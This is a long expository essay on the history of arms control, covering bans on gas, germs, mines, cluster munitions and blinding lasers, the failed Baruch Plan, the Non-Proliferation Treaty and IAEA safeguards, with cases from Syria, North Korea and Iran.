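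Others argue that hostile aims defeat arms control, however good the inspection. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is impossible between states that might go to war, which are the only states that need it. Japan's exit fits his argument, since Japan left once it wanted to dominate East Asia. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's hostile aims do not matter if its rival can detect cheating quickly and respond. The model explains much less well why a government openly leaves a treaty that it could verify, as the United States did in 2002.

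Governments may also use arms control to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman cite research by John Maurer showing that the United States favoured limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. They answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal. But its rival has to agree, and a country that is catching up may expect better terms later. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads. China has just over 600 and could have 1,000 by 2030, so it has much the same reason to refuse a limit now as the Soviet Union did in 1964.

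## Weapons that states agreed to ban: gas, germs, mines and blinding lasers

The Cold War nuclear agreements left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Other treaties ban a weapon altogether, and several have outlasted those agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrain weapons from ancient India to the present and examines why some worked. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, kept or did in war.

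Their explanation begins with whether governments want a ban. A government weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which can mean the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians or the threat to political stability. Military value counts most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but they can decide a war, so the major powers have given up gas and kept nuclear weapons.

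A ban can be unworkable even when governments want it. Armies need a clear line, and "no gas" is clearer than a rule about which targets gas may hit. Soldiers must be able to obey the rule in combat, and each government needs a way to check whether the others are obeying it. A ban is also easier to achieve when only a few states have to agree. The table gives some of Scharre and Lamberth's ratings.

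| Type of rule | Rated wholly or largely successful | Rated failed, short-lived or collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using a weapon | Expanding bullets (1899), gas and germs (1925), fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980), blinding lasers (1995) | Crossbows (1097, 1139), gas shells (1899), bombs dropped from balloons (1899, 1907) |
| Ban on having a weapon | Biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993), anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) | Intermediate-range missiles (1987), after the Cold War |
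| Rule on where or how to use a weapon | – | Bombing of undefended cities (1907), submarine warfare (1907, 1930, 1936), mines near civilians (1980) |
| Limit on numbers | Nuclear weapons and launchers (from 1972) | Warships (1922, 1930, 1936), conventional forces in Europe (1991) |
| Ban on placing weapons somewhere | Antarctica (1959), the Moon (1967), the seabed (1971) | – |

Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge, though, that many of the successes involved weapons that were not particularly effective. And no state was close to stationing weapons on the Moon. A good rating therefore does not mean that states gave up much.

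Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status seems to have little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing cities in the Second, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 to restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, has mostly worked. They think fear that the enemy will reply in kind restrains armies at war far more than law does. This is persuasive for rules on wartime use but less so for bans on possession, because governments rarely let foreign inspectors count and destroy their weapons unless a treaty obliges them to.

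### Gas in two world wars

Delegates at The Hague agreed in 1899 not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon that did not yet exist. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, argues that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles. This was a poor defence, since Germany had already fired chemical shells at British and Russian troops, though without effect. Britain released chlorine within months, and soon both sides were firing gas shells despite the declaration.

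Gas terrified soldiers but had little influence on the outcome of the First World War. It killed about 90,000 people, fewer than 1 per cent of the war's dead. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, only 2 or 3 per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, and wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal.

Businesses then accidentally helped bring about a stronger ban. After the war, American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive budget cuts. Both campaigned by wildly exaggerating what gas could do. Price and Tannenwald argue that the campaign backfired by frightening the public and putting a ban back on the agenda.

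At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like any other weapon. The treaty containing the ban never took effect because France did not ratify it, but its wording became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The delegates found the ban easy to accept because they thought it only repeated the one from 1899 and would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war.

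In the United States, chemical companies, veterans' groups and the army's Chemical Warfare Service lobbied against even this weak rule, the Geneva Protocol, and the Senate shelved it in 1926. Senator David Reed argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than blowing him up or stabbing him with a bayonet. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began but hardly used them in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none. Germany used poison gas to murder people in the Holocaust, but made no significant use of it against armies that could retaliate.

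### Was gas taboo, or just not very useful?

Military historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that modern armies gave up gas because it does not work for them. A mask and protective suit cost around $500 per soldier, while nothing a soldier can carry will stop a large high-explosive bomb. Armies that win by moving fast also don't want to contaminate ground they are about to cross. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin, a nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. An army would need tons of sarin to cause mass casualties in the open. Devereaux doubts that Stalin would have held back a war-winning weapon when German troops were approaching Moscow.

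Price and Tannenwald reply that there was never a military consensus that gas was useless. It would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels in the Pacific. The United States did not use it there, even though, they say, Japan posed no threat of retaliation. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint in Europe either, because the same governments bombed each other's cities and expected to be bombed in return. Many armies were also poorly prepared for chemical war, partly because legal and moral objections had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

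Gas remains useful against people without masks. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) reviewed its use since the First World War and found that chemical and biological agents had considerable value against insurgents. Devereaux accepts that gas can help a weak army fight another weak army or terrorise civilians, and most of its use since 1918 fits that description.

Low military value therefore explains well why the strongest armies found the ban easy to keep, but not why governments that did find gas useful have lied about using it. Governments don't usually deny using a weapon merely because it is outdated. Iraq gassed Iranian troops for years before admitting it in 1988, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule and were only defending their homeland.

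The taboo was also selective. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In an interview for BackStory's history programme *Rules of Engagement*, Price attributed the taboo's strength more to history than to law, because the longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed nobody should use it.

### Why chemical companies supported the 1993 convention

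The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further than the Geneva Protocol. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling gas, and requires members to destroy any stockpiles they have. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Members must declare their weapons, weapons plants and many ordinary chemical factories. The convention sorts chemicals by how much legitimate use they have. Sarin and mustard gas have almost none, so the rules on them are strictest. Thiodiglycol can be used to make mustard gas or ink for ballpoint pens. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but companies now use it in huge quantities to make plastics. In routine inspections, OPCW staff visit declared factories and check that the activity there matches the declaration.

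Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover up equipment, put away documents and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. These provisions address the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors will learn too much. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria.

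Chemical companies had fought the Geneva Protocol, but they helped to write the 1993 convention. They advised negotiators on which chemicals to list and how to protect trade secrets, and let them hold trial inspections at working plants. Chemical weapons brought these companies little income, since governments usually made nerve agents in their own factories. The industry's reputation had also suffered badly after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and journalists later exposed Western firms that had supplied the Iraqi and Libyan weapons programmes. Companies expected inspections whatever they did, so they preferred to influence the rules.

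The convention also penalizes countries that stay out. Since 2000, its members have not been allowed to trade some of the listed chemicals with them. The main American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost its member companies $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, a few days before it took effect. The ban itself would have cost the industry little, so, like DuPont with the ozone treaty, it had a strong commercial reason to support joining.

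### Stockpiles, Syria and Ukraine

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared chemical weapons, according to India's National Authority for the convention. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks, and both missed the final deadline of 2012. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants around the clock and watched the work on closed-circuit television. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

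Syria shows how much a state can leave undeclared. It joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, OPCW investigators later found that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine, and that Islamic State had used mustard gas. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention, but this did little to change Assad's behaviour.

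Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the 2013 attack was strengthening the norm against gas, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. Assad's later attacks make that judgement look too hopeful. He still denied them, so the taboo affected what his government said but gave little protection to civilians without masks.

Inspectors gained proper access only after Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria's new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents and recovered its full rights. After the bombs were destroyed, 19 of the 26 questions inspectors raised about the original declaration were still open.

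Russia's conduct is a more serious problem for the convention, because Russia is a major power. In 2017 it finished destroying its declared stockpile, which had been the world's largest. Britain holds Russia responsible for a 2018 attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent. It also accuses Russian troops of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian soldiers, which the convention allows for policing but forbids as a method of warfare. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, describes the norm as under more pressure than at any time since the convention was signed.

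The OPCW is also short of money. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that month that they had not paid about €20 million, a quarter of the 2026 budget. She said she had asked every division to pause operations from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)).

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapon, including its development and production. States could agree to it more easily because the United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Military planners considered germs slow and unpredictable, and American officials worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries.

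The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. When it signed the convention, the Soviet Union was building a new and much larger weapons programme, which Scharre and Lamberth say continued into the 1990s. Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, ran much of the programme under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research.

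Other governments had some warning in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate at the site. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. As with the Soviet whale catches, the deception lasted for years because no outsider had the right to inspect.

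In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The draft would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. Germs are harder to inspect for than gas because a few vials are enough to start a weapons programme. A company can also make vaccines and anthrax in the same fermenters, then clean them before inspectors arrive.

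American drug and biotechnology companies opposed routine visits. Their trade secrets may be a particular strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and an inspector could take a sample away on a swab. They also feared that an unfounded suspicion would damage a company's name. These worries had grown in 1994, when Russian officials toured American Pfizer plants during an exchange of visits between Russia, Britain and the United States, and suggested that the plants had military uses. The industry would accept investigations of well-founded accusations, but wanted strict limits on more regular inspections.

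In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger business secrets and national security. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. Other members wanted to continue, but at a conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up.

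It is hard to say how much the companies contributed to this result, because the government shared their objections and had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of making germs, to study the threat. Foreign inspectors might have taken these projects for a weapons programme. President George W. Bush's administration was also sceptical of arms treaties in general, so it might well have rejected the protocol without any lobbying. But the industry's opposition deprived the protocol of the kind of business support that had helped the chemical convention through the Senate.

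American chemical companies faced a trade penalty if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspectors mostly needed to check what a plant made and how much. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The United States already belonged to it when a protocol to add them was proposed, so American drug companies risked no such penalty by opposing the protocol, and they thought inspectors might see their most valuable trade secrets.

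### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, and they can still do so decades after a war. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allowed armies to use mines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians or mark the minefields, and many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, although such totals were rough estimates.

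In 1992 six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, far short of the consensus they needed. The following year they agreed only to tighten the rules on using mines. That October, Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa and challenged them to return within a year to make a treaty of their own. The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 states signed in 1997, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

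Because supporters had left the consensus forum, they could refuse to weaken the text. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban applied. The other states rejected both requests, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China stayed out too. The treaty was therefore much stronger than anything the three largest military powers would have accepted, but it did not bind them.

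Companies put up little resistance. A typical mine cost between $3 and $30, so few companies depended on mine sales. Armies had more to lose, though many officers thought mines had seldom decided a battle and had often injured their own troops.

Members had removed or destroyed over 53 million mines by 2022. Dozens of countries stopped producing them, and the legal trade nearly disappeared. The treaty probably did not cause all of the fall in trade, because the United States had halted its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. The campaign's researchers counted about 25 casualties a day from mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. Clearance contributed a lot to this fall, and the treaty helped by requiring members to clear their land and by attracting money for the work. Casualties rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

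The treaty also influenced some states that never joined. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But the pledge was a policy, which is easier to reverse than a treaty. President Trump dropped the restriction in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send such mines to Ukraine.

Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Commonly, 5 to 15 per cent of these bomblets, or more, fail to explode and then act much like mines. In 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo. It prohibits them "under any circumstances", but its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia insisted on wording that would let it keep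 an artillery shell containing two anti-tank bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth think it was clever to put such exceptions in the definition, because "no cluster munitions" carries more moral force than "some cluster munitions".

By 2022 no signatory had used cluster munitions, and 29 countries had destroyed their stocks. The convention also affected business in the United States, which has not joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The military conduct of states outside the convention has been harder to influence. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have used cluster munitions, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023.

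### Russia's neighbours leave

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Five withdrawals from the mine treaty then took effect within two months: those of the three Baltic states in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's that February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

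All five countries border Russia and cited the growing military danger from it, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* explains that the war changed how these governments saw the risks of disarming alone. Russian minefields also helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which made mines look more valuable to a small country defending a long border.

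Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined the Ottawa Convention only in 2012 and had destroyed around a million mines by 2015. Its Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that the country could now plan to bring mines back. Finland and Lithuania also intend to manufacture mines, so the withdrawals may create new companies with an interest in keeping them legal.

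Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that withdrawing needlessly endangers civilians. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that self-deactivating mines could reduce that danger, and that Russia's neighbours might reconsider the treaty. Campaigners answer that such mechanisms fail too often, and that a child can set off an active mine as easily as a soldier can. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not force governments to leave.

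In June 2025, Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree to leave the treaty. But under the treaty's exit clause, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several members objected that the text does not allow this. The clause was meant to keep the ban in force during war, when armies most want to break it, but it also gives a state that expects a war a good reason to leave before it starts.

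About 160 countries remain in the treaty, but most of them do not face invasion by a neighbour that uses mines. The five that left had given up more than most members by renouncing mines, and they withdrew when the threat grew. They had received no matching commitment in return, because the neighbour they feared had never joined the treaty.

### Blinding lasers

At a conference in the autumn of 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers by consensus, though they failed to agree on mines. The new protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lasers were becoming small and cheap enough to make such weapons practical, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for a ban before any army used them in large numbers.

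Governments gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. They may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, with much the same effect in battle. Lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remain legal even if they sometimes blind people, because blinding is not their purpose. The United States cancelled an army laser programme around the time of the conference, and a Chinese company had only recently begun to advertise a portable blinding weapon. No army yet relied on such weapons, and no large industry depended on selling them.

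The laser ban's focus on purpose also helped it last. The delegates of 1899 had tried to anticipate how gas would reach the enemy and banned projectiles that spread it, but Germany released gas from canisters instead. The laser ban covers any laser designed to blind, whatever its power or wavelength, so engineers cannot get around it just by changing the technical design.

Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon in time. Crootof calls it a poor precedent for such rules, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success partly to its narrow scope. They also point out that blinding lasers would have had military value and that many armies could build them. The protocol may therefore have prevented some weapons, but no government has yet had to accept a serious disadvantage to comply with it.

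## Nuclear technology: the failed plan for international ownership and the treaty against spread

The atomic bomb was much harder to restrain than blinding lasers. In 1946 only the United States had it, and many American officials expected to keep that lead for years. The American government still proposed to hand the bomb and the industry behind it to an international authority. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. In 1968 governments agreed on a more modest treaty, which leaves nuclear technology under national control and is meant to stop more countries from making weapons with it.

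### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

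In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check. Producing fuel for power stations and producing explosives for bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a lawful plant's owner intended. A single plant for enriching uranium (concentrating the form that can sustain an explosion) would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognise a plant built on an unfamiliar principle.

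The consultants thought rivalry was the deeper problem. If each country could own plants that could quickly be switched to making bombs, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat first.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, linked to the United Nations, to take over the dangerous stages. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. It would also study atomic explosives, so that no government could overtake it. Countries and companies could get licences for research reactors and, later, power stations. These would run on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, so the licensed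 reactors would have been more dangerous than the consultants thought.

International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could seize the plants on its territory, but this would warn other governments, which would have similar plants within reach.

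Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages, beginning with scientific information and ending with the bombs. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another industrial country's five-year bomb project by up to a year.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

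Baruch had changed the plan in ways that favoured American business and government. Under his version, private companies would keep mining and refining uranium, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself.

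Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. His plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Baruch made the veto his main issue. Acheson and other critics thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, other states could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

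The order of the stages mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped after the survey and given up little.

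In December 1946 the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### A lost opportunity?

Those who see the Baruch Plan as a lost opportunity can point to its terms, which were already one-sided before Baruch made them more so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Roosevelt had also not followed the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's advice in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began.

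Zaidi and Dafoe think that better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Inspection would also have shown the United States where to attack, the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Soviet leaders had reason to fear such an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted to threaten Soviet atomic plants with nuclear attack unless Moscow accepted the plan.

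American support was also weak, because the government was confident of its lead and had little reason to give it up. Many officials believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up soon, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

The pessimistic reading is more convincing. Even under the original report, the United States would have given up its bombs last, and it is hard to imagine Stalin accepting that. But historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and nobody tested how the Soviet government would have responded to a fairer offer. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

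### The bargain of 1968

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Meanwhile the United States was promoting civilian reactors abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that recipients did not use it for weapons.

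The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that can supply it promise to cooperate. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

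| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International authority | Private companies, under supervision | National control | National control |
| Plants able to make bomb material | International authority | International authority | National control | National control, with inspection outside the five |
| Existing bombs | United States gives them up last | United States gives them up once controls work | Destroyed within three months | Five states keep them |
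| Response to cheating | Early warning lets other states act | Punishment without a veto | National law; Security Council keeps its veto | Security Council, with a veto |

The NPT therefore relies on inspecting national plants, which the consultants of 1946 had called unworkable. The treaty was easier to negotiate because neither superpower had to give up any nuclear weapons, and both now wanted to stop other countries from getting them. The Soviet Union was especially concerned about West Germany.

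The resistance came from industrial countries without the bomb. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets, while their American and British competitors would escape inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection too. The standard inspection agreement also limited routine checks to selected points in each plant. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

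The disarmament promise has no deadline. In 1995 the non-nuclear members gave up their best chance to demand one when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. In January 2025 the world still had 12,241 nuclear warheads, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

### How the inspectors check

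The checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A member signs an agreement covering all its nuclear material, declares how much it has and where, and hands over the designs of its plants. The IAEA checks the designs and divides each site into areas where it can measure what enters and leaves. Plant operators record every movement of material, and the government reports the totals. Inspectors then compare the records with the material by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, cameras record activity and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

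Accounting alone cannot rule out the theft of plutonium from a large plant. Suppose a plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 400. It should have 1,100 left. If inspectors measure 1,097, the 3-kilogram gap may be due to theft, plutonium stuck in the pipes or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At such plants, the IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors who are there almost constantly.

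When a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. Its board of 35 countries can find the government in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

The early safeguards mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only when it gained much wider access after the Gulf War. In 1997 its board approved an Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit other locations at short notice. Inspectors can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary.

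A larger weakness is that a member can still lawfully enrich uranium under inspection, learn most of what it needs to make a bomb, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

### Reactor sales and India's bomb

Countries could also profit by selling reactors with few checks on their use. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept IAEA inspectors. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. It had refused to join the NPT, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

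The NPT already required members to insist on inspection when they exported nuclear material and equipment. But France had not joined, and exporters were competing hard for orders. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. The American company Westinghouse had wanted the reactor order, but the US government would not let it offer that technology. France agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

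After India's test, seven leading exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept inspection of what they bought and promise not to use it for explosives. With a common rule, an exporter was less likely to lose an order by insisting on inspection. But France and West Germany would not accept a ban on selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology, so the guidelines asked only for restraint. American pressure did more to stop particular sales. South Korea cancelled its order from France in 1976, and France abandoned its sale to Pakistan in 1978.

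Pakistan acquired uranium-enrichment technology another way. The engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch company that served an enrichment business, took centrifuge designs home in 1975. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The suppliers did not agree until 1992 to sell reactors only to non-nuclear states that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection. They exempted India in 2008 after the United States pressed them to. American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors to India, and the American government wanted a partner against China. The group's rules are not legally binding. It decides by consensus, so the exemption needed the agreement of even those governments that had doubts about rewarding a country outside the NPT.

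### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspection until 1992. It said it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

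The safeguards had detected probable cheating by North Korea, but other countries had to decide how to respond. In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two modern reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal held for eight years, though both sides complained of delays and the reactors were never finished. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that only one day remained of its earlier notice of withdrawal. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

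UN sanctions have not reversed the programme. China, North Korea's main trading partner, has feared the government's collapse more than its weapons.

### Iran under attack

Iran has been an NPT member since 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

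By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent suitable for weapons (Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). That material contains about 265 kilograms of the fissile form, uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States then joined the attacks.

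Iran said the board's finding had given Israel "political cover", and halted cooperation with the IAEA in July, according to Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025). A tentative agreement to resume inspections failed that November, after UN sanctions had returned. The United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February 2026.

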